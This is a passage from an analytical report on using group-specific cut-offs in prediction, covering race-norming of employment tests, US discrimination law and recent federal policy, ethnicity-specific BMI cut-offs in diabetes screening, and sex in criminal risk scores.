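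The Justice Department threatened to sue the Service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

### What the committee found

In its 1989 chapter on scoring, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the National Academies committee put the average correlation between GATB scores and supervisors' ratings at a modest 0.3. It also found that a single formula fitted to everyone did not underpredict the performance of Black workers and, if anything, slightly overpredicted it.

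Accuracy was therefore no reason to raise Black applicants' scores. In 72 studies with enough workers to compare, supervisors rated Black workers who scored at the white average 0.2 standard deviations lower than white workers with the same score. Among white workers, a test-score difference of a full standard deviation predicted a rating gap of that size. A predictor based on these figures would have set a considerably higher cut-off for Black applicants. The committee gave the figures little weight because the samples were small and the supervisors may have been biased.

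The committee based its case for adjusting scores on error rates instead. It illustrated this with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who had taken the test and been rated by their supervisors. Gottfredson, a critic of the committee, simulated raising Black carpenters' scores until good workers in both groups had about the same chance of passing. The last column below shows the results of that simulation.

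| | White | Black | Black, with raised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who fail the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Poor workers who pass | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Poor workers among those who pass | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |

A good Black carpenter was more than three times as likely to fail the test as a good white one. But a Black carpenter who passed was about three times as likely to be a poor worker as a white one who passed, and raising the scores widened this second gap. The committee recognized both problems and decided that the errors of an imperfect test should not fall most heavily on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination."

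### How large an adjustment equal chances require

The committee worked out how many points would give equally good workers the same scores on average. Scores and performance are measured here in standard deviations, with the white average at zero on both scales. Suppose both groups have the same spread and the same formula, performance = r × score, where r is the correlation between score and performance. If the minority group's average score is −m, its average performance is −rm.

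Now work backwards from performance to score. White workers whose performance is y have an average score of ry. For minority workers with the same performance, the average score is:

−m + r(y + rm) = ry − (1 − r²)m

The adjustment is therefore (1 − r²)m. When the correlation r is 0.3, the adjustment is 91% of the gap in average scores, so it differs little from ranking people within their group, which removes the whole gap. It would be zero with a perfect test. An employer who only wanted accurate predictions would make no adjustment, whatever the value of r, because the same formula fits both groups.

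The committee thought the loss of accuracy was small. If a job office referred the top 20% of white applicants and used raw scores for everyone, it would refer 4% of Black applicants. Ranking within groups would raise this to 20%. In the studies that allowed the comparison, it would lower the correlation between the scores used and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. The benefit of testing is proportional to this correlation, so the employer would lose about a tenth of that benefit. The loss would be about a fifth if the test did overpredict Black workers' job performance, and it would matter more to employers with ten or twenty candidates for each job.

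This was affirmative action in the narrow sense. The committee estimated that a Black applicant at the 84th percentile of their group had a 50% chance of being a better-than-average worker, compared with 56% for a Hispanic applicant and 60% for a white applicant at the same percentile of their own groups.

The committee recommended keeping some adjustment but being more open about it. Employers would see each applicant's percentile, the group used to calculate it, and the applicant's chance of above-average performance. The committee also proposed referring everyone who qualified on either raw scores or within-group percentiles. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would get six and decide how much weight to give to diversity.

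Gottfredson objected that the committee had presented a political choice as a scientific one. Any imperfect test fails the committee's standard if the groups' average scores differ, even if it predicts equally well for both. The remedy also did not fit the harm, because able white people with low scores were wrongly rejected too, as the committee acknowledged, but their scores would stay the same. These objections are strong. Statistics can be used to measure how a weak test's errors fall on each group, but not to establish that one group's errors deserve a correction and another's do not. The committee justified that distinction by the history of discrimination, which is a moral argument.

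### The 1991 ban

The official background to a civil rights bill that President Bush vetoed in 1990 included the committee's idea of fairness. When this became widely known, the sponsors of the next bill were already struggling to deny that it would lead to quotas. According to Gottfredson, they accepted a ban on score adjustments with almost no opposition.

The ban became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It forbids employers and agencies to adjust the scores of, "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the ..." employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011).

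Congress's ban on group-specific cut-offs in employment tests has no exception for cut-offs that would make predictions more accurate. Suppose a test gives women five marks fewer than men who would do the job equally well. Passing women at 50 and men at 55 would correct the error, and the weakest man and woman to pass would have the same expected performance, but it would still be illegal. A higher pass mark for a group whose performance the test overpredicts would also be illegal. The employer can look for a better test, give this one less weight or collect other evidence, but it has to score everyone in the same way.

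The Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) concluded that the ban did not prevent the state from using "expanded certification", a procedure for adding candidates from underrepresented groups to the list that a hiring manager considers. The opinion relied partly on Senator Edward Kennedy's explanation that a cut-off meant the minimum score a candidate needed to be considered at all. The ban may also not cover every hiring algorithm. Kim (2022) suggests in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a predictor based on information from a CV, rather than on answers to set tasks, might not count as an employment test.

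An employer outside the ban would still be subject to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination at work. The Supreme Court has twice applied Title VII to pensions based on accurate predictions. Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for a woman. The Court ruled in 1978 that an employer could not make women pay more for their pensions, and in 1983 that an employer could not give women smaller monthly pensions. The Court said that "even a true generalization about the class" was not a sufficient reason (quoted in Ho and Xiang, 2020, *Affirmative Algorithms*).

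Craig v. Boren (1976) concerned a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. About 2% of young men had been arrested for drink-driving, compared with 0.18% of young women. The difference was large, but about 98% of the men bound by the higher age had not been arrested. The Court struck down the law for breaching the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional rule that governments must treat people equally.

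### Race in admissions after 2023

The Equal Protection Clause applies to public universities, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies the same standard on race to private colleges that receive federal money, which nearly all do. A college that classifies applicants by race must pass strict scrutiny by showing that it has a compelling reason and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that reason.

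For twenty years some affirmative action passed this test. In 2003 the Supreme Court rejected the University of Michigan's undergraduate system, which gave underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale, but allowed its law school to consider race as one part of a judgement about each applicant. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Court also ruled against the more flexible use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

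The Court found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for judges to measure, and that their policies had no clear end point. It also objected that race counted against some applicants, since places are limited and an advantage for one applicant is a disadvantage for another. It held that the universities stereotyped students by assuming they would bring something distinctive to campus because of their race. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as any credit is for the applicant's own qualities, such as courage.

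A college that used race only to predict grades more accurately could answer the first objection, because grades are easy to measure. It could also say that it had tested the link between race and grades instead of assuming it. But its predictor would still judge each applicant partly by the record of other people of the same race, and the pension cases suggest that this is unlawful even when the record is accurate. Race would also still count against some applicants, and the college would have no obvious date to stop using it.

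The college would also struggle to argue that it needed to use race. Gaebler and colleagues found that even adding test scores, which predict grades much better than race does, raised the average grade of an admitted class only slightly. A race-aware predictor used for admissions would therefore almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. This would be true whichever race it favored, because the Court held, in a passage quoted by the Department of Justice (2025), that equal protection must mean the same for people of every race. A predictor that followed the College Board's figures, for example, would set higher SAT cut-offs for Black applicants and be just as hard to defend.

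Courts have said little about group-aware algorithms. The closest ruling is State v. Loomis (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score that took account of a defendant's sex, because including sex made the score more accurate. The defendant raised only a due process claim, so the court did not decide whether the score violated equal protection. When Kim wrote in 2022, there was no case law on whether designers may take race into account to make an algorithm fairer.

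### Different thresholds and different tracks

Even before the 2023 decision, legal scholars were looking for ways to use race that these rules might allow. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes two ways of using race in a risk score. One is to set different thresholds, such as labeling white defendants high-risk at a score of six or above and Black defendants at eight or above. Hellman agrees with most scholars that this is probably unconstitutional. The other is to use race to decide which facts count toward a person's score, which she calls putting people on different tracks. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, the algorithm could count it only for white defendants.

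Hellman's defence of separate tracks draws on two practices that lower courts have allowed without strict scrutiny. One is the census, which asks people their race. A federal court upheld this in 2000 because collecting information is different from using it to treat people differently. Hellman infers that a racial classification counts as discrimination only if it affects someone fairly directly. She argues that in the housing example, race only determines how another fact is used, so its effect is indirect.

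The second practice is the use of suspect descriptions. After a victim in Oneonta, New York, described an attacker as a Black man, the police questioned Black residents, and a federal appeals court found that this was not a racial classification. In Hellman's view, this is because the police were relying on a generalisation about eyewitnesses, not one about Black people. She argues that the algorithm similarly relies on a generalisation about what can be inferred from housing, given a person's race. She cautions that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice and that the case law may not have a consistent logic.

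The analogy with suspect descriptions is weak. A predictor uses race because of how other people of that race have behaved, whereas a suspect description includes race to identify one particular person whom a witness saw. The predictor's use of race is much closer to the profiling that Hellman contrasts with such descriptions.

Hellman's argument also has a mathematical problem, because whether a predictor includes a generalisation about the group itself can depend on where the designer puts zero on the scales. The college that predicted grades from an exam and school grades used the formula 2.0 + 0.10 × exam + 0.05 × school grades for group A, and swapped the two weights for group B. Both formulas start from 2.0, so group membership seems to affect only the weights, as Hellman's argument requires. But if the college counts exam marks from 8 instead of 0, and school grades from 5, group A's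 formula has to start from 3.05 and group B's from 2.90 to give every applicant the same prediction as before. Group B's formula then appears to contain a flat penalty of 0.15.

With a single exam mark, tracks and thresholds can be the same rule. In the entrance exam, requiring a 50% predicted chance from everyone admits the same people as setting cut-offs of 55 marks for As and 68.9 for Bs. Hellman could reply that her argument was not meant to defend this predictor, because the predictor relies on a difference in base rates, which is a generalisation about the groups. That reply is consistent, but her defence then does not cover base-rate differences, the most common reason for an accurate predictor to set different cut-offs.

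### Race in the design of a predictor

Kim argues that courts should first ask whether using race to make an algorithm fairer is discrimination at all. She thinks many scholars wrongly start by assuming that any such use is discrimination, then look for a justification under affirmative action law. Governments often act with race in mind without classifying anyone, for example when they collect health statistics by race and decide where to put a vaccine clinic.

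Much of the work of building a predictor is of this kind. Suppose a company finds that supervisors rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. If it drops the ratings from its data, it makes that decision with race in mind. White applicants may then have a smaller chance of being hired, but they had no right to benefit from biased ratings. Kim makes the same argument for collecting more data on a small group and for choosing a fairer label.

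At the other extreme, she expects courts to reject rules that give each group a fixed share of places, including separate cut-offs chosen for that purpose. The outcome is less certain for cases in between, such as methods that use race to train a predictor but withhold it when the predictor assesses new people, as with the rule that favoured long hair. Kim thinks designers will be legally safer if they can justify removing each feature, for example because its data are unreliable, than if they let software remove features until the groups' results match.

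More controversially, Kim argues that a predictor may sometimes use the race of the person it is assessing. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court said that one can test whether something caused a decision by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Kim argues that the algorithm should be compared with the one its designers would have built if they had not considered race, not with the same algorithm after changing the applicant's race. But there is no single such alternative, because the designers might have chosen other data or another method, and even removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else. A rejected applicant may therefore be unable to show that race made the difference.

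The strongest reply is that a contest can be unfair even if no one can tell who would have won under fair rules. Suppose an employer held a lottery for a job and gave each white applicant one ticket and every other applicant two. No white applicant could prove that they would have won with two tickets, but the employer would still have treated them differently because of race. Kim points out that a race-aware predictor can help some white applicants and hurt others, while the lottery hurts all of them. But discrimination law protects individuals, so someone whose score would be higher if they were of another race can complain even if other members of their group gained.

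Her argument is much stronger for decisions made while designing a predictor. Once an employer has removed biased ratings from the data, it can apply the same formula to everyone, so changing an applicant's race would not change their score. Her argument also fits what is left of the law after 2023 better than a defence based on diversity would.

An employer has to be careful about changing a test after people have taken it. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because hardly any minority candidates would have been promoted. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit but did not have strong evidence that it would lose one. Kim and Hellman read the decision narrowly, because some of the firefighters had spent months studying for that exam. On their reading, an employer can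 still design a fairer test for the future.

### Adjusting for an institution's own discrimination

Ho and Xiang are more pessimistic about avoiding strict scrutiny. They see no real difference between Michigan's 20 points and a lender's use of different credit-score cut-offs for Black and white applicants, because lowering a group's cut-off by 20 points is the same as adding 20 points to its scores. Such cut-offs would also violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars lenders from making decisions based on race. So an American bank could not legally use the race-specific rules that Hardt and colleagues tested, including the one that only maximised profit.

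They also don't think it helps that race may be one of hundreds of inputs. Michigan's system also considered grades, test scores, essays and much else, and one cannot tell how much race matters from the number of inputs.

Ho and Xiang suggest treating algorithms the way courts have treated preferences in government contracts. Courts have sometimes let a government favour minority-owned firms if it had strong evidence of discrimination that it had taken part in, and if the preference was no larger than the evidence justified. Under this approach, the University of Michigan might have justified adding 20 points to minority applicants' scores if it could have shown that its own past practices, such as favouring the children of alumni, had put them at an average disadvantage of 20 points.

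Such a correction also makes predictions more accurate if the discrimination took the form of a biased exam. But if an institution's past discrimination left people with less training, so that they would do worse now, compensating them would mean accepting a lower predicted outcome.

Kim replies that few institutions could use this argument, because evidence of past discrimination is hard to find and collecting it would help people sue the institution. The argument also would not help an agency whose algorithm is biased by bad data from elsewhere. Ho and Xiang concede much of this, and warn that courts could also rule out reliance on the contracting cases. The 2023 decision left room for remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, so the argument survives in principle. But it cannot justify adjusting employment test scores, which the 1991 Act bans directly.

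### Federal policy since 2025

In an executive order of April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement a low priority, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. The Department of Justice removed this liability from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025. The Department of Education (2026) did the same on 24 July 2026, as did the Department of Health and Human Services, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

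A college with a single cut-off that excludes most applicants from one group therefore no longer faces action by these departments on that ground alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens may not sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. Rejected job applicants, however, can still sue employers over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, in the same Act that banned race-norming, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

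The administration argues that the threat of liability pushes institutions to count people by race and adjust the results. The history of the GATB supports this, since the Employment Service began race-norming for that reason. But the threat also gave institutions a reason to replace tests that excluded people without predicting much. Without that threat, a college has less reason to replace a neutral but inaccurate test.

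Policy on proxies for race and sex has become stricter. In July 2025 the Justice Department published guidance for organisations that receive federal money, which Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) describes as non-binding. Under this guidance, a neutral criterion is unlawful if an organisation chooses it as a substitute for race or sex, for instance by recruiting in certain areas because of their racial make-up. This would cover much of what economists call colour-blind affirmative action. The guidance conflicts with a 2007 opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy, who thought that schools could choose sites and recruit students with racial diversity in mind, as long as they did not classify individuals by race.

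As Hellman explains, the Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to a neutral rule if officials adopted it because of its effect on a racial group, but not if they merely knew about the effect. A college may therefore use an applicant's address because it predicts grades, even if this lowers one group's share of places. A college that uses the address because it reveals race risks strict scrutiny, whichever group it wants to help.

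The federal government has also challenged Colorado's SB24-205, a state law that requires developers to look for such effects. The law prohibits "algorithmic discrimination", including unintentional disparate impact. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

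The US government argues that developers can prevent unequal results only by using race and sex when they build their models (quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). It adds that in hiring and admissions, making an algorithm more favourable to one group makes it less favourable to another (PPC Land, *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*). It also objects that Colorado's AI law exempts some efforts to increase diversity (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*).

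When the number of places is fixed, one group's gain is another's loss under any correction that changes who gets in, including the removal of biased ratings. If courts fully accepted the zero-sum argument, they would threaten the kind of race-aware design that Kim defends most convincingly.

| Type of rule | Scale on which the groups' cut-offs differ | Likely legal reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
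| One test mark for everyone | Predicted outcome, if the mark means different things | Lawful in admissions; employers may have to justify the test |
| Different marks by group, for accuracy alone | Raw score | Illegal for employment tests; by race, almost certainly illegal in admissions |
| Percentiles within each group, or equal approval rates | Usually both | Illegal for employment tests; by race, almost certainly illegal in admissions |
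| Separate formulas by race, one predicted cut-off | Raw score | Hellman and Kim defend some versions; very doubtful in admissions since 2023 |
| One formula for everyone, with race used only to find and fix bad data | Possibly predicted outcome | Probably lawful, though the Colorado case puts pressure on it |
| Neutral criterion chosen to raise one group's share | Usually predicted outcome | Disputed; the Justice Department calls it an unlawful proxy |
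| Adjustment for the institution's own proven discrimination | Raw score, sometimes predicted outcome | Possible with strong evidence, but not for employment test scores |

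## Diabetes screening and sentencing: is an accurate difference unfair?

Doctors in the United States openly use a different weight cut-off for some ethnic groups when deciding whom to test for diabetes, and few people object, although employers there may not use a different pass mark for each race. Risk scores in sentencing are far more controversial, even when including a defendant's sex makes them more accurate. The screening cut-offs and the sentencing scores both use the same mechanism as the two cut-offs in the entrance exam.

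### Lower weight cut-offs for some ethnic groups

Body-mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Type 2 diabetes is more common at higher BMIs, so doctors use BMI as a raw score to decide whom to test. People from several ethnic groups tend to develop the disease at a lower BMI than white people do.

The American Diabetes Association's standards for 2026, *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), advise doctors to consider testing adults who have another risk factor and a BMI of at least 25, or at least 23 if they have Asian ancestry. Risk factors include being African American, Latino, Native American or Asian American. Everyone else should start testing at age 35. A 30-year-old Black American with a BMI of 26 therefore qualifies for a test, while a white American of the same age and BMI with no other risk factor does not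 qualify until age 35. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, recommended in 2021 that doctors screen people aged 35 to 70 who have a BMI of at least 25, and said that 23 may be a suitable cut-off for Asian Americans.

*Identifying and assessing overweight obesity and central adiposity* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the health service in England, sets the usual BMI cut-offs at 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity. It lowers them to 23 and 27.5 for people with an Asian, Middle Eastern, Black African or African-Caribbean background.

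*Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on where such cut-offs should be. The researchers used the medical records of 1,472,819 adults in England who did not have diabetes at the start. Over a median of six and a half years, doctors diagnosed it in 97,823 of them. The researchers fitted a curve relating BMI to new diagnoses in each ethnic group, adjusting for age and sex. They then found the BMI at which each other group had the same rate of new diagnoses as white people with a BMI of 30, and did the same for a BMI of 25.

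| Group | Same risk as a white person at 30 | NICE's cut-off for obesity | Same risk as a white person at 25 | NICE's cut-off for overweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 23.9 | 27.5 | 19.2 | 23 |
| Arab | 26.6 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 23 |
| Chinese | 26.9 | 27.5 | 22.2 | 23 |
| Black | 28.1 | 27.5 | 23.4 | 23 |

NICE's lower BMI cut-offs for South Asians do not favour them when judged by predicted risk. A South Asian with a BMI of 26 is at greater risk than a white person with a BMI of 30, but only the white person counts as obese. Setting the cut-offs at the same predicted risk for both groups would be awkward, though, because doctors would have to tell South Asians with a BMI of 20 that they were overweight.

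Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022), in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, made a similar calculation from a national survey of 19,335 adults. They estimated that 1.4% of white Americans aged 35 with a BMI of 25 have diabetes, compared with 3.0% of Hispanic, 3.5% of Black and 3.8% of Asian Americans of the same age and BMI. A doctor would have to test about 71 of these white patients to find one case, but only 26 of the Asian patients. Asian Americans reach the white rate of 1.4% at a BMI of 20, Hispanic Americans at 18.5, and Black Americans below 18.5. These cut-offs are rough estimates, with ranges that extend up to 23 or 24. The figure for Black Americans is far below the 23.4 found in England, so a cut-off that is accurate in one country may not be in another.

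Both American guidelines lower the BMI cut-off only for Asian Americans, although Black Americans with a BMI of 25 have diabetes almost as often. This seems to be because people believe the two groups' higher rates have different causes. The USPSTF says that BMI underestimates risk in Asian people because their body composition is different, whereas it links the prevalence of diabetes more generally to social factors such as income and access to good food. In terms of the entrance exam, BMI is a biased exam for Asian Americans, while Black Americans have a different base rate. A predictor trained only to be accurate would lower the cut-off for both groups, regardless of the cause.

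The categories are crude, so a single cut-off for "Asian ancestry" is too high for some patients and too low for others. In the English data, the equivalent of a BMI of 30 is three points lower for South Asians than for Chinese people. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* reports that, among members of a Californian health plan, diabetes was more common in Filipino and South Asian adults than in Chinese adults of similar weight.

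### Doing without the group

A single BMI cut-off misses more cases in some groups than in others. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening Criteria* followed patients at community health centres under the 2015 criteria, which covered overweight people aged 40 to 70. The criteria identified 54.5% of the white patients who went on to develop abnormal blood sugar, 50.3% of the Black patients and 37.7% of the Hispanic patients. The rates were lower for Black and Hispanic patients because more of them developed it when they were young or at a normal weight.

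One solution is to stop using BMI and test everyone aged 35 to 70. *Screening for Prediabetes and Diabetes* found that this approach performed most similarly across racial and ethnic groups. It means testing many more healthy people, but a blood test is cheap, and the USPSTF found little evidence of harm beyond possible short-term anxiety. A college with a fixed number of places can't admit more applicants in the same way.

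Another solution is to measure what differs between the groups. NICE lowers its BMI cut-offs for people from the listed backgrounds because they are prone to carry fat around the waist, which BMI does not measure. It also recommends dividing waist by height, and it uses the same scale for this ratio for all ethnicities, with risk starting to increase at 0.5. Doctors who know this ratio have less need to know a patient's group, just as the college could ignore group membership once it knew who had taken the preparatory course.

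Doctors disagree much more about race in other clinical formulas. The American Diabetes Association uses ancestry to decide whom to test, but not to interpret the result. Black Americans average about 0.3 percentage points higher than white Americans on A1C, a blood test for diabetes, but the cut-off for a diagnosis is 6.5% for everyone. The association warns against using race as a proxy for poorly understood genetic differences, and notes that Black and white patients with the same A1C seem to have a similar risk of complications.

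The best-known dispute is over a standard American formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test. From 2009, the formula multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying research had better kidney function than others with the same blood result. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 17.3 got a 20. Patients can start accruing time on the transplant waiting list when their estimate falls to 20. Like the BMI cut-offs, the adjustment was an attempt at accuracy, but it could make Black patients, a disadvantaged group, wait longer for a scarce organ. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race.

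### Sex in risk scores

American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at defendants in Broward County, Florida. Of those with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Across the scale, women reoffended as often as men who scored about two points lower.

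A judge who treats everyone with a 7 as high-risk is therefore stricter with women. To hold both sexes to the same predicted risk, the judge would need a cut-off of about 9 for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, mainly by detaining fewer women, without increasing crime.

This correction also raises men's predicted risk. Suppose that four-fifths of the defendants with a certain score are men, and that 62% of these men and 48% of the women would reoffend. A sex-blind tool gives all of them a 59% risk. Adding sex lowers the women's predicted risk by 11 points and raises the men's by 3. The change is small for each man, but there are four times as many men as women.

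Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the tool took account of his sex. The state replied that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that using sex to improve accuracy served the interests of institutions and defendants and had no discriminatory purpose. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

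But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Reports must also warn judges about the tool's weaknesses, including that its scores describe groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.

The court was right that ignoring sex makes the score less accurate for both sexes. But the claim that accuracy benefits defendants is true only for those whose risk a sex-blind score overstates, and Loomis was not one of them. The better defence of the decision is that a man has no right to a score that is too low, especially when ignoring sex also makes women's scores too high.

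### Who loses, and what the decision says about them

Four differences might explain why people rarely call lower BMI cut-offs a preference but argue about using a defendant's sex in sentencing. Some explain this better than others.

- **Who gains.** An Asian American with a BMI of 24 gets an extra blood test, and nobody else loses one. When a court takes account of sex, women gain and men get higher scores.
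- **Scarcity.** Blood tests are plentiful, whereas transplant kidneys and college places are not. But courts do not hand out a fixed number of prison terms either, so scarcity cannot explain the dispute over sentencing.
- **Blame.** A sentence condemns the person who receives it, and a blood test does not. People may accept being tested because of what others in their group are like, but being punished for it is different.
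- **Whether people can change the trait.** They can change neither their ancestry nor their sex, so this cannot explain why only one of the two practices is controversial.

The most important factors seem to be who gains from the decision and whether it involves blame. The kidney formula supports the first, since it involved no blame but became controversial because it could make a disadvantaged group worse off.

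In *When Is Discrimination Unfair?*, Kuhn and Osaki (2022) ran an experiment to test what makes Americans see a group-based decision as unfair. In 2020 they gave 642 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, short stories about an employer choosing between a Black and a white applicant with equally good résumés, interviews and references. In some stories the employer disliked dealing with people of one race, or had customers who did. In others the employer expected employees of one race to perform worse, based either on a neighbour's remarks about lateness and carelessness or on reliable statistics collected by a large network of local business owners. The rejected applicant was Black in some stories and white in others. Respondents rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale, which the researchers recoded as −3 (very unfair) to 3 (very fair).

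On average, respondents saw no difference between statistical discrimination and discrimination out of dislike. They cared much more about the employer's reasons. Their fairness ratings were about 0.9 points lower when the employer acted on a neighbour's gossip instead of good statistics, or on personal dislike instead of customers' dislike. When the employer had reliable statistics, the average rating was slightly on the fair side. Liberals, moderates and conservatives responded similarly to the quality of the reasons.

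Respondents as a whole rated the same decision about half a point less fair when the rejected applicant was Black. Liberals and moderates accounted for this difference, while conservatives rated the decisions slightly more fair than unfair whichever applicant was rejected. Kuhn and Osaki suggest that about half of the respondents, mostly conservatives, value an employer's right to decide, and that the other half care more about helping the group with lower incomes. Both halves also want to apply the same rules to each race.

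The sample was younger and better educated than the country's population, though reweighting it to match national surveys changed the results little. The stories were about human employers and race, so the results may not apply to algorithms, medicine or differences by sex. Although the results can't settle what is fair, they suggest that many people will accept a group-based difference if the information behind it is good, and that good information matters less to some of them when the person who loses out belongs to a disadvantaged group.

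### The case for calling it a consequence of information

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that unequal error rates do not make a predictor unfair. Hedden imagines a crowd in which each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Some coins are weighted, and every coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reports the number on each person's coin as their chance of heads, and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

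Nobody could predict better than this, and the predictor does not even know which room a person is in. Now suppose that the coins fall exactly as often as their labels say:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances on the labels | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
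| Share of predicted heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The base rates are equal, but every figure below them in the table differs between the rooms. Errors are more common in room B only because its coins are harder to predict. Hedden checks eleven proposed criteria of fairness, and only calibration within groups holds. The other ten can all fail in a case where nobody has been treated unfairly, so none of them is necessary for fairness.

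Hedden agrees that rooms differ from races and sexes, since nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being there does not affect their coins. But one fair case is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary for fairness. It does not settle whether unequal error rates are unfair when injustice helped to cause them. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of a problem, and that people can use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision.

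Hedden's case also leaves out what people usually complain about, which is a cut-off that differs by group. The predictor has one cut-off for both rooms on the label and on the predicted chance, since these are the same number. A variation that Hedden discusses in a footnote comes closer. The coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor now has to use the room. Hedden would be inclined to allow this and give up the idea that fairness requires ignoring group membership. Many people will find this less obvious than the original case, since the predictor now has no information about a person except their group.

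Eva (2022) proposes a different test in *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking*. The gap between two groups' average predictions should equal the gap between their base rates. Any predictor calibrated within groups passes. The group-blind predictor in the three-grade exam fails because its predictions average 49% for group A and 41% for group B, a gap of 8 points, while the base rates differ by 30. The sex-blind predictor for the music course also fails.

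Eva's test is good at detecting predictors that exaggerate or hide a difference between groups, but a predictor can pass it and still be terrible. One that ignored the exam and gave every A a 60% chance and every B a 30% chance would pass. So would one that gave each group's best applicants the lowest predictions in that group. The test can therefore only be a minimum requirement. Even as a minimum, it will not persuade people who think a group's base rate is itself the result of injustice, because they may not want the predictions to reproduce that rate.

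The more practical argument for using group membership is that ignoring it hurts people. If a clinic has 710 tests for 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, it will find about 10 cases if it tests only white patients and about 27 if it tests only Asian patients. A court that ignores sex detains women who are less dangerous than men it releases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal fairness criteria "can harm the very same groups one ostensibly sought to protect" (quoted in Zhu, 2025, *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*).

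This argument is strong when the people who gain from the information include those it singles out, as in diabetes screening, but weaker when some people gain and others lose. The total number of correct decisions or cases found counts everyone equally, so it doesn't show whether the same group keeps losing. The size of the gain matters too. On real credit scores, letting the cut-off differ by race raised a lender's profit by only 0.7%, and someone could reasonably give up that much to avoid treating people differently by race.

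### Judging people as individuals

Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence. Every prediction draws on what other people did, including one based on a criminal record or, as Aigner and Cain noted, a test score. So although it does seem wrong to punish a man more because other men commit more crimes, removing sex would not have made Loomis's score any more individual. It would also make women's scores depend on a mostly male group.

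A better version of the complaint is about choice. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means taking seriously how they have shaped their own lives and respecting their ability to choose. This version does not require anyone to avoid statistics. It can also explain why the two cases differ, because a court that predicts a crime doubts that the defendant will choose to obey the law, whereas a doctor who offers a blood test implies no doubt about the patient's choices.

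This complaint applies to much more than sex. COMPAS also uses information about housing, jobs and crimes committed by friends and relatives, none of which is the defendant's own choice to commit a crime. A court that accepted the complaint would have to give up most of the tool and rely mainly on past convictions. That may be the right way to decide how much punishment someone deserves, but it is less convincing for decisions about supervision or treatment, where the court is trying to prevent harm and less accurate predictions also hurt people.

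### Unequal chances for people who would succeed

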